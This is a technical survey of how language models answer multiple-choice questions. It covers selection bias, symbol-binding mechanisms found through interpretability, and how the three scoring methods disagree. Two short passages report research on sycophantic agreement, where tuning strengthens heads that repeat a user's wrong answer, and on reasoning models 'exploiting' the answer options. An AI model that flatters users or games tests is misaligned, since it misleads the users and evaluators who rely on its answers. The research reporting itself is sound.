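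| Model | Best cloze accuracy | Accuracy with letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

InstructGPT scored one point higher than GPT-3 with cloze scoring and 36 points higher with letters, so most of its improvement came from making use of the lettered format, which also lets a model compare the options directly. Codex did even better, which suggests that symbol binding doesn't require instruction tuning. Training on code may help because code constantly links names to values. It was not enough on its own, though, since a version of GPT-2 trained on code did no better than the original.

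### Selection bias

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues gave the first full account of selection bias, based on 20 models and three benchmarks. In one test, they moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
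|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo with the options in their original order, but beat it when every right answer was moved to A. The two Falcon models scored almost the same in the original order, but the base model did best when the right answer was always C, and the instruct model when it was always D.

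The researchers measured the bias as the standard deviation of the model's recall across the letters. Recall for a letter is the share of questions the model gets right when that letter is the correct answer. The standard deviation is zero if the model does equally well on every letter.

The bias could come from the letters or from the positions of the options. Zheng and colleagues separated these two causes by shuffling the labels and then removing them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the labels in their usual order and 5.1 with shuffled labels, but only 1.0 when the model wrote out the chosen option without any labels. They concluded that a preference for particular letters was the main cause.

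This conclusion is less secure for some open-weight models. Removing the labels raised the standard deviation of Llama 2 13B from 7.5 to 9.6, but the researchers also had to switch those models to a form of cloze scoring, so the scoring changed along with the prompt. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) still found selection bias in some newer models, including a tendency to avoid D, but its test could not distinguish a bias about the letter from a bias about its position either.

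Prompting did little to help. GPT-3.5 Turbo's standard deviation was 6.1 with an instruction to consider the options fairly and 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning.

### Correcting the bias

One remedy is to ask each question in several orders and average the probabilities for each option's content. Four rotations of the options are enough to put every gas under every letter once, but they make the test four times as expensive. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, PriDe, which assumes that the observed probability of a letter has two separate parts:

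P_observed(letter) ∝ P_prior(letter) × P_content(option with that letter)

The prior is the model's general preference for the letter. To estimate it, they take the logarithm of the observed probability and average it over the four rotations. Since each letter has appeared with each option once, the content part is the same for all four letters and drops out:

P_prior(letter) ∝ exp(average of log P_observed(letter) over the rotations)

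They do this for a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and average the results. For every other question, they divide the observed probabilities by this prior. The method needs no answer key. Here is how it would work on the original photosynthesis question, with invented numbers:

| | A (oxygen) | B (carbon dioxide) | C (nitrogen) | D (helium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
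| Prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Corrected | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The model's answer changes from oxygen to carbon dioxide because much of the probability of A came from a general preference for that letter.

On MMLU, PriDe reduced Llama 30B's standard deviation from 8.5 to 3.6 and raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 54.0%, with 15% more computation. Averaging all four rotations raised accuracy more, to 57.2%. PriDe can also add bias to a model that had little: Llama 2 70B's standard deviation rose from 4.1 to 5.7, perhaps because one average prior did not suit all the questions.

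PriDe corrects only the letter probabilities. *Look at the Text* (2024) examines whether the written answers of instruct models are as sensitive to option order as their letter probabilities. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that selection bias persists even after supervised fine-tuning and attributes this bias to weak symbol binding.

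### Attention, probing and patching

Researchers look at a model's internal activity to learn how it performs symbol binding, because changing the prompt can reveal that binding fails but not how it works.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads, of which each layer has many, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the end of the prompt, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector k at every token so far:

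weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The head then adds up information from these tokens in proportion to their weights. If one token's weight is close to 1, the head in effect copies that token's information.

Information in the model passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in the line "B. Carbon dioxide", the hidden state at "B" cannot contain information from the words "Carbon dioxide". The hidden state at the line break after the option can contain information about both the letter and the gas.

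Researchers use simple classifiers called probes to test whether a hidden state contains particular information. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses that information. Activation patching tests more directly whether it does. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes to match the first.

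### Correct letter heads

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to Chinchilla, a family of base models from Google DeepMind. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26% on MMLU with letters, about the same as guessing, but 32% when they scored the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% with letters and 65% with the text.

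In an easier test, the models had to pick which of four options matched a given word fragment, which required no factual knowledge. Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not to match the letters to the options. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that small models fail to learn this skill because lettered questions are too rare in the training data, not because the skill is inherently hard.

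In the 70B model, 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 other components accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter's score. Copying the activity of these 45 components from one question into another recovered most of the model's accuracy. The most important were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and raise the probability of that letter.

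These heads depend on others that the researchers call content gatherers, which bring information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. In the original photosynthesis question, a content gatherer would collect information from "Carbon dioxide", and a correct letter head would use it to find "B".

The hidden state at "B" contains nothing about carbon dioxide, so the head must find the label another way. Lieberum and colleagues proposed that it uses the label's position in the list, here second. To test this, they kept only the small part of the queries and keys that seemed to encode list position. With the labels A to D, this worked as well as the full queries and keys. With random capital letters, it recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the heads appear to rely partly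 on list position and partly on the familiar letters.

That may be why models do worse when the labels are in an unusual order, as in the relabelled photosynthesis question. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo's MMLU accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%.

### When the letter appears

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested open-weight models on a task that also needs no outside knowledge. A typical question is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model could write the colour itself without a mistake, so any errors in answering with a letter came from the format.

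Researchers ran each question with the right answer under different letters, then patched the hidden state at the end of the prompt from one run into another, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, layer 24 was the first where patching changed the chosen letter. On a harder benchmark, they traced most of this layer's effect to a single attention head.

They also converted the hidden state at each layer directly into token probabilities, as if it were the last layer. The right letter gained most of its probability a few layers later, mainly at layers 26 and 29. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right set of letters only near the last layer. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the label at that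 position.

Training checkpoints from the base version of Olmo 7B give the clearest evidence of when the skill develops. With three solved examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy on the colour task was near chance after 80,000 of roughly 652,000 training steps and near 100% after 100,000. It therefore learned symbol binding early in pretraining, before any instruction tuning.

### Choosing first and labelling later

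If the model chooses an option before it finds the letter, its hidden states should contain the choice before they contain the letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for this order in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using a version of the colour task and 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark.

The first probe read the hidden state at the line break after each option and predicted whether that option was correct. It worked well from the middle layers onwards. A probe trained on the science questions also worked perfectly on the colour task in the middle and late layers, so it had probably not just learned features of science questions.

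A second probe predicted which of the four options was right from hidden states at tokens after the list. It succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in late layers at the words "Answer: (". In ordinary questions the second option is always B, so the probe could have been relying on either the option's position or its letter.

Wong and colleagues therefore reassigned the letters without moving the text or retraining the probe. In the relabelled photosynthesis question, carbon dioxide is listed second but labelled A. At the line break after the list, the probe still identified the position of the right option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, it identified the letter but not the position. This is good evidence that the choice of content becomes readable before the choice of letter.

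The researchers then patched only the part of the hidden state that a probe reads. They compared the original question with versions in which either the letters or the contents had changed places, and measured:

faithfulness = (patched − changed) / (original − changed)

Each term is the model's raw score for the letter that was right in the original question. A result of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the score.

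Patching the second probe's signal at the line break after the list had almost no effect, while patching it at the opening bracket before the answer raised faithfulness above 1. The probe can read the early signal at the line break, but the experiment does not show that the model uses it. Wong and colleagues think the model converts the early choice into a form that controls the answer. But the early signal might also be a by-product, and the model might instead use the line breaks after the individual options.

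Patching the first probe's signal at those individual line breaks did affect the answer. When the researchers matched options by letter, faithfulness was 0.87 and 0.75 for Llama in the two kinds of changed question, and 0.45 and 0.38 for Qwen. When they matched options by content, it was close to zero or negative. They interpret this as a sign that the signal is linked to the letter. A simpler explanation is that carbon dioxide is right in both versions, so copying its "correct" signal back onto carbon dioxide changes very little.

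When the hidden state after an option in the original prompt was copied in full to the same option in a prompt with the letters swapped, the model returned to the original letter, with a faithfulness of 1.02 for Llama and 0.76 for Qwen. The state after "Carbon dioxide" apparently contains its label as well as its content. This complicates the two-stage account, because part of the binding may already happen while the model reads the list.

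In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) also found useful information at these line breaks, in 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For a single attention head, they compared the query at the end of the prompt with the key after each option and took the best-matching option as the head's answer. Answers from the best heads were more accurate than the letters the models gave, by up to 27.4 percentage points on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and 49.8 on a dialogue test. Disabling such heads reduced the models' accuracy to near chance.

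Some models therefore identify the right option internally but output the wrong letter. The largest gains may be so large partly because the researchers added two options that were never correct, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which could have attracted some of the models' answers.

### Base and instruct models compared

Both models that Wong and colleagues studied had been post-trained, so their results cannot show whether tuning created the mechanism. Results from Chinchilla and the Olmo checkpoints suggest that it can develop in pretraining alone.

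In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They swapped labels in MMLU questions, as in the relabelled photosynthesis question, and patched one attention head at a time. Nine of the ten late heads that most influenced the letter were the same in both versions. The late heads' effects correlated at 0.96 between the two versions, and the ten strongest had almost the same average effect (0.118 and 0.117).

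Tuning changed a different group of earlier heads much more. These heads carry an answer suggested in the prompt, such as a user's mistaken opinion, to the position where the model responds. The ten strongest in the instruct model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Tuning can therefore make a model more likely to repeat a user's wrong letter while hardly changing how it finds a letter.

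*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a related task, in which models match items to cultural identities. The same heads were active in base and instruct models, but the binding signal was much stronger after tuning.

The comparison by Chen and colleagues includes only questions that both versions answered correctly before and after every swap. It shows that successful binding works in much the same way before and after tuning, but not whether tuning makes binding succeed more often. The most detailed studies of open-weight models also test only models with up to 9 billion parameters, prompted to answer immediately. Larger models, or models that reason at length first, may work differently.

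Base models can be less accurate on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.5% on open-ended questions and 62.5% on multiple-choice ones. An answer counted as correct only if the next token matched exactly, so some of the gap may come from badly formatted answers.

Tuning does not reliably reduce selection bias either. Zheng and colleagues measured the following standard deviations, in percentage points, for Llama 2 on MMLU:

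| Size | Base, no examples | Chat, no examples | Base, five examples | Chat, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 23.0 | 13.5 | 12.6 | 11.1 |
| 13B | 7.5 | 14.3 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| 70B | 4.1 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 7.7 |

The chat model was less biased than the base model at 7B but more biased at the two larger sizes. However, the researchers gave all these models the same plain-text prompt, without the chat template. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, adding the template raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct from 84.5% to 91.0%.

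## Three ways to score a multiple-choice answer, and why they disagree

Even when a model correctly links each option to its letter, an evaluator has to decide how to determine the model's answer. The evaluator can compare the probabilities of the four letters at the start of the reply, compare the probabilities of the options' full text, or read the reply the model writes. These methods can give different answers for the same model and question.

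### The formulas

First-token scoring takes the most probable letter:

answer = the letter a among A, B, C and D with the highest P(a | prompt)

Suppose an instruct model receives the photosynthesis question and gives these invented probabilities to the first token of its reply:

| A | B | C | D | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

A is the most probable letter, so the evaluator records "oxygen". But with greedy decoding, the model writes "The correct answer is B". Suppose every reply that starts with "The" continues with "correct answer is" and a letter, which is B with a probability of 0.90. A sampled reply then chooses B with a probability of 0.03 + 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.85. First-token scoring counts only the 0.03 from replies that start with B.

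"A" is also an English word, so some of its 0.04 could belong to replies such as "A plant takes in carbon dioxide", and its small lead may have nothing to do with oxygen.

Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt and compares how probable each option's text is after the question. For an option y of n tokens, the evaluator can use the total log-probability, log P(y | question), or its mean per token:

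mean(y) = log P(y | question) / n

The mean is a form of length normalisation, which offsets the disadvantage of long options. With invented numbers again:

| Option | Tokens | Total | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Carbon dioxide | 2 | −1.8 | −0.9 |

"Oxygen" has the higher total score, but "Carbon dioxide" has the higher mean score per token. Some evaluators divide the total by the number of characters instead, so the result depends less on how a model splits words into tokens.

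Normalisation can also overcorrect. If "Carbon" contributes −1.7 and "dioxide" only −0.1, the average is good mostly because the second word is easy to predict after the first. A predictable ending would raise a wrong option's average in the same way.

In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply t and the evaluator applies an extraction rule to it:

answer = extract(t)

The rule for extracting the answer may be a text pattern, such as "answer is" followed by a letter, or a second language model that reads the reply. Either should return B for "The correct answer is B". Unlike the other two methods, this one can fail to return an answer, because the tested model may refuse, reach its length limit or write something the rule cannot parse.

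### Letters and written answers in 2024

*Look at the Text* explains that evaluators adopted first-token scoring because base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret. Ranking the probabilities of the answer options avoided this problem. Evaluators kept the method for instruct models, even though these models could answer in words.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two answers differed. They tested six instruct models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. They used four versions of the instruction, ranging from "select ONE of the listed options" to stricter demands for a single letter and a sample question with its answer. They asked each question ten times with the options shuffled, and used a fine-tuned language model to classify the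 written replies.

These are the MMLU results with an instruction to give only a single letter:

| Model | Answers that differed | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
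| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two methods can produce similar accuracy scores even when they record different answers. Mixtral scored almost the same under both, but its recorded answers differed on one question in eleven. Some of those differences cancelled out in the score, and in other cases both answers were wrong. For Llama 2 7B, the recorded answers differed on more than half the questions, but accuracy differed by only 6 points.

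Adding a sample question to the prompt widened the gap between first-token scoring and the written answers for most of the models. The sample ended with "Answer: C", and first-token scoring recorded C for about 85% of Llama 2 70B's survey answers, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread much more evenly. The sample had apparently raised the probability of the letter C as the first token without having the same effect on the answers the model wrote.

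Refusals caused another part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused as many as 51.4% of the survey questions and all 895 questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. First-token scoring still recorded a letter for each of the 895. Those letters might be useful for measuring moral knowledge, but someone who asked the model the same questions would get no answer. The 895 questions are only about 6% of MMLU's test set, so they explain little of the 51.4% mismatch.

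### Which answer is more stable

A written answer would be a poor replacement if it changed whenever the evaluator reordered the options or made a typing error. *Look at the Text* tests this by asking each question repeatedly with small changes and computing the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ P(aᵢ) log₂ P(aᵢ)

Here P(aᵢ) is the share of runs that gave answer aᵢ. Entropy is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the runs split evenly between two answers. The table shows the results with shuffled options, except for the last column, which shows how often the two methods disagreed on the original questions.

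| Model | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.96 | 0.62 | 35.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.04 | 0.68 | 51.4% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.87 | 0.56 | 56.8% |

Written answers were clearly more stable than first-token answers for every model except Mistral, whose two kinds of answer usually agreed. The same pattern held when words were misspelled or reordered. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, written answers also had less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe, which divides out a model's general preference for each letter.

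Some of the disagreement arose because the first token wasn't the answer letter. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the letter was the third token, and Llama 2 began with a space, so it was the second. Using the probabilities at those positions made the probability-based answers slightly more stable, but the written answers were still better. Gemma had an especially large accuracy gap, scoring 30.2% from first tokens and 50.8% from written answers.

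### Newer open-weight models

Open-weight models released after Llama 2 can show the same mismatch. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) counted how often the most probable first token on MMLU was a valid letter. This happened on only 9.5% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B and 10.7% with Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, but on 85.9% with Qwen2 7B.

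Yet Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1% by ordinary first-token scoring. The four letters received little of the probability, but their ranking by probability was still highly informative about the answer. Gemma 2 9B scored only 33.9%, but this rose to 70.2% when the prompt told it to answer only with one of the options. A model that does not begin its answer with a letter may therefore get a reasonable first-token score or a misleadingly low one.

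Cappelletti and colleagues proposed a remedy called prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply. They inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" after the marker for the assistant's turn and compared the letters as usual.

| Model | First-token accuracy | With an instruction in the prompt | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
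| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

Prefilling raised the MMLU scores of all eight models in the study and improved their calibration. Even so, a letter was the most probable next token in only 41.2% of Phi-4's prefilled replies. Because the evaluator writes the start of the reply, prefilling is a better test of a model's knowledge than of its ordinary behaviour.

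Scores can also depend on how the space before the answer letter is tokenized. After "Answer:", many models treat a space and the letter B as one token, which differs from the token for B alone. An evaluator can end the prompt with the space and look for "B", or leave the space out and look for the joined token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these choices on 15 open-weight models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The joined token gave higher accuracy on MMLU for all of them, usually by less than 3 points, but that was enough to change the leader from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On HellaSwag, the choice changed the score of Qwen 2.5 72B by more than 11 points.

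*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can differ from what a model is about to write. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question that ended with its own instruction to answer with a letter, then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right and offered five numbers from 10 to 90. With their reasoning mode off, three Qwen3 models almost always began by answering the quoted question. In one example, Qwen3 4B wrote "A" and then "50".

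The scoring software used only the probabilities of the five numbers. In that example, these added up to about 5 × 10⁻¹², but the software rescaled them to add up to 1 and returned a forecast. Across the three models, the forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62, although the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than a constant guess of 50%.

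This was a forecasting task, so the result is weak evidence about Qwen3's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions. If anything, the models' tendency to begin with a letter should help first-token scoring. More generally, rescaling makes an answer's probability look normal even when the model would almost never give that answer.

Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling them. In the invented example above, the sum is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.09, below their warning level of 0.5. They also advise evaluators to check the most probable token overall, let the model continue writing, and make sure that the permitted answers start with different tokens. A score can still be useful when this sum is low. In a second task, "True" and "False" had almost no probability, yet comparing the two still predicted whether the model's answers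 to trivia questions were right, with an AUROC of 0.86.

Current models can also start their replies very predictably. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on school maths problems, the instruct version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995, while the base version spread its probability more widely. Forcing the instruct model to start with other tokens barely changed its accuracy. If it starts its replies to multiple-choice questions just as predictably, and with a word rather than an answer letter, the four letters together have a probability of at most 0.005 on average.

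### Models that reason before answering

First-token scoring does not work for a model that always writes out its reasoning, because the first token comes long before the answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, therefore used only written answers for the reasoning models among the 27 models they tested. Scoring written answers removes the mismatch between letters and text, but evaluators have to allow the model enough tokens to finish.

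An output limit that suits a one-letter answer can leave almost no responses to score. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' environmental decisions, short limits made about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models unreadable. Comparing the options' probabilities instead only partly solved the problem. When the researchers let the models finish and then asked for the chosen option in a fixed format, they could read at least 96% of the responses from every affected model.

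Even with a generous token limit, a model sometimes fails to finish its reasoning. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) allows up to 4,096 tokens and still finds this in a small share of responses, mostly because the model repeats itself. Extraction rules that worked well on finished responses often found no valid answer in the unfinished ones.

Reasoning also changes what a multiple-choice question measures. A model can work out its own answer, compare it with the options and try again if nothing matches. Raman and colleagues compared accuracy with options, A_MC, and accuracy on the same questions without them, A_FT. If a model knows the answers it gets right without options and guesses the rest among k options, its expected accuracy with options is:

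A_FT + (1 − A_FT) / k

They call any accuracy beyond this "exploitation":

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT) / k]

For example, a model that gets 60% right without options should reach 70% with four options by guessing the rest. If it reaches 82%, E is 12 points.

Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score well above their free-answer accuracy. When models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice accuracy remained a good guide to their free-answer accuracy. Replacing one option with "No other option is correct" also reduced the gap. That option was the right answer in one question out of k, where k is the number of options, so a model could not rely on the list containing the actual answer.

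Some of this "exploitation" may be legitimate, because options can clarify what a question asks for, such as the unit or the level of detail. Raman and colleagues also marked free answers with a program that required numbers and formulas to match, which may have rejected some acceptable answers. Their measure shows how much the options help, but it cannot separate test-taking tricks from useful context.

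### Errors in reading the answer

A person reading a model's reply can nearly always tell which option it chose. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had four people read 1,000 replies from eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The readers agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 98.5 (0 is chance agreement and 100 is complete agreement).

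Automatic methods did nearly as well when the prompt required a fixed format. Agreement with the readers was 97.9 for text patterns, 98.4 for xFinder (a language model trained to extract answers) and 94.1 for first-token scoring. Without the format instruction, agreement fell to 90.7 for text patterns and 74.7 for first-token scoring, but was still 95.8 for the larger xFinder model. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement fell to 84.3 for text patterns and about 90 for both versions of xFinder.

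These errors changed what the experiment seemed to show about reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 MMLU questions.

| Prompt | Accuracy, text patterns | No pattern found | Accuracy, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 57.8% | 5.5% | 59.7% |
| Reason first | 57.6% | 8.2% | 60.3% |
| Required format | 57.7% | 0.6% | 58.0% |
| Five solved examples | 60.3% | 0.8% | 60.7% |

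When text patterns are used to extract the answers, reasoning appears to make no difference compared with a required format. When xFinder is used, reasoning adds 2.3 points, and 3.6 on science and mathematics questions. The text patterns failed to find the answer in many of the longer replies and counted them as wrong, which hid the benefit of reasoning.

The failure rate depends heavily on the model as well. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often text patterns found no answer:

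| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.1% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 2.6% | 12.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 21.8% | 47.4% | 32.4% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1% | 69.9% | 83.0% |

A ranking based on these patterns would partly measure which models write in the expected form. Larger models often did better, but not always. The patterns failed on 21.2% of Apertus 70B's GPQA replies and only 4.9% of Apertus 8B's.

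Language models also make errors when they extract answers. Some replies argue for one option and then name another, such as a reply that places most Venus figurines in Europe but concludes "B. Africa". Others endorse several options in turn. The human readers marked both kinds as having no valid answer, but xFinder usually picked an option. In a test with 1,000 altered replies of each kind, its larger version flagged 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers.

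The readers' rule is strict for contradictory replies, since a teacher would probably just grade the final choice. An extractor that solves the question itself is harder to defend. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder replies that did not commit to any option. For one type of reply, the larger version still chose a letter 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. The extractor had apparently solved the questions itself, which would give the tested model credit for answers it never gave.

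A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much better at scoring replies. On the survey answers, Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching was right 55% of the time and Mistral 7B, before fine-tuning, only 35%. Mistral was right 96% of the time after fine-tuning on 80 labelled replies, and 99% after 1,000. The test replies came from the same models as the training replies, so accuracy could be lower on replies from a new model with a different style.

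### Questions that suit letters and questions that suit text

First-token and cloze scoring can disagree even on a base model that never writes a preamble, because the model can compare the options when they are lettered, while cloze scoring rates each option separately as a continuation of the question. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using the per-token mean for cloze scoring. The table shows average accuracy without solved examples.

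| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande (filling a gap in a sentence) | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The pattern follows from the kinds of questions in each benchmark. Many MMLU questions begin "Which of the following" or include "None of the above", which makes little sense unless the prompt lists the options. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, which is very close to what a model does in pretraining. Adding solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gap between the formats, but even with ten examples, the worse format often still scored lower.

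Lee and colleagues then tried to choose a format for each question. When they trained a small classifier on labels that people had assigned by sentence structure, accuracy was lower on nearly every benchmark than with the better format used throughout. A classifier trained on the formats that had worked for the model did better. It raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, but lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU. The researchers conclude that testing models with fixed formats underestimates what they can do.

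The classifier's gains may be too large, because it also received the position of the correct answer. If a model tends to choose A, the classifier could learn to use letters when A is correct and cloze scoring when it isn't, which would raise accuracy even if the model knew nothing more about the question. Consistent with this, Qwen3 0.6B with its own classifier scored 81.2% on WinoGrande, a two-option test on which it had been near chance, while the much larger Qwen3 8B Base scored 71.3%. A fair test would hide the answer from the classifier. This problem doesn't affect the large differences between benchmarks, which don't depend on the classifier.

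### The case for each method

First-token scoring needs only one run of the model per question and no rule for extracting the answer. It works on base models and mid-pretraining checkpoints, which may not write a usable reply. It is a good choice when the answer letters have most of the probability, or when the evaluator has confirmed on a sample that the letter ranking agrees with the written answers. It requires token probabilities, so it suits open-weight models better than most commercial ones.

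Cloze scoring is useful for small or partly trained base models that have not learned symbol binding. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, for example, did better with the options' text than with letters. Cloze scoring also suits questions that are unfinished sentences. It takes one calculation per option, and its results depend on the choice of length normalisation. OLMES, a testing standard, uses whichever of the letter and cloze formats gives a model the higher score.

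Generated-answer scoring comes closest to what a user sees, including refusals and badly formatted replies. It is also the only one of the three methods that suits models that reason before answering. Its drawbacks are that the responses are long and the scorer may misread them. If evaluators publish the share of replies from which the scorer could not extract an answer, readers can judge how much that risk matters.

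None of the methods is neutral when comparing a base model with its instruct version. First-token scoring can penalise the instruct model for writing a preamble before its answer, and generated-answer scoring can penalise the base model for continuing to write after its answer. If scores from both methods change in the same way after tuning, that is much stronger evidence that the model's knowledge has changed than a change in only one.

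### Matching free answers instead

All three methods depend on a list of options, and the options themselves can contain clues to the answer. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. The model's accuracy was 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. Wrong options evidently differ from right ones in ways a model can learn. This does not prove that models use such clues when they can also read the question.

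Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching. The tested model receives the question without the options and writes a free-form answer. A second model then receives the question, this answer and the correct answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. For the photosynthesis question, it should accept "CO₂" for "Carbon dioxide".

They first tested the idea on difficult maths problems, where a program can reliably check free-form answers. They compared several scoring methods with the program's marks on Qwen2.5 7B's responses, using Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

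| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Cloze | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without the correct one | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matches the free answer to the correct one | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the free answer to the correct one | 0.98 |

Such a small model could match answers so well because matching is much easier than solving the problem. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where no program can check the answers, recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

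The low figure for multiple choice comes from comparing it with whether the model could produce the answer without seeing any options. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them. This shows that multiple choice is a poor measure of free answering, which is the skill most users need. It may still measure some knowledge, since a person who recognises the right answer but cannot recall it also knows something.

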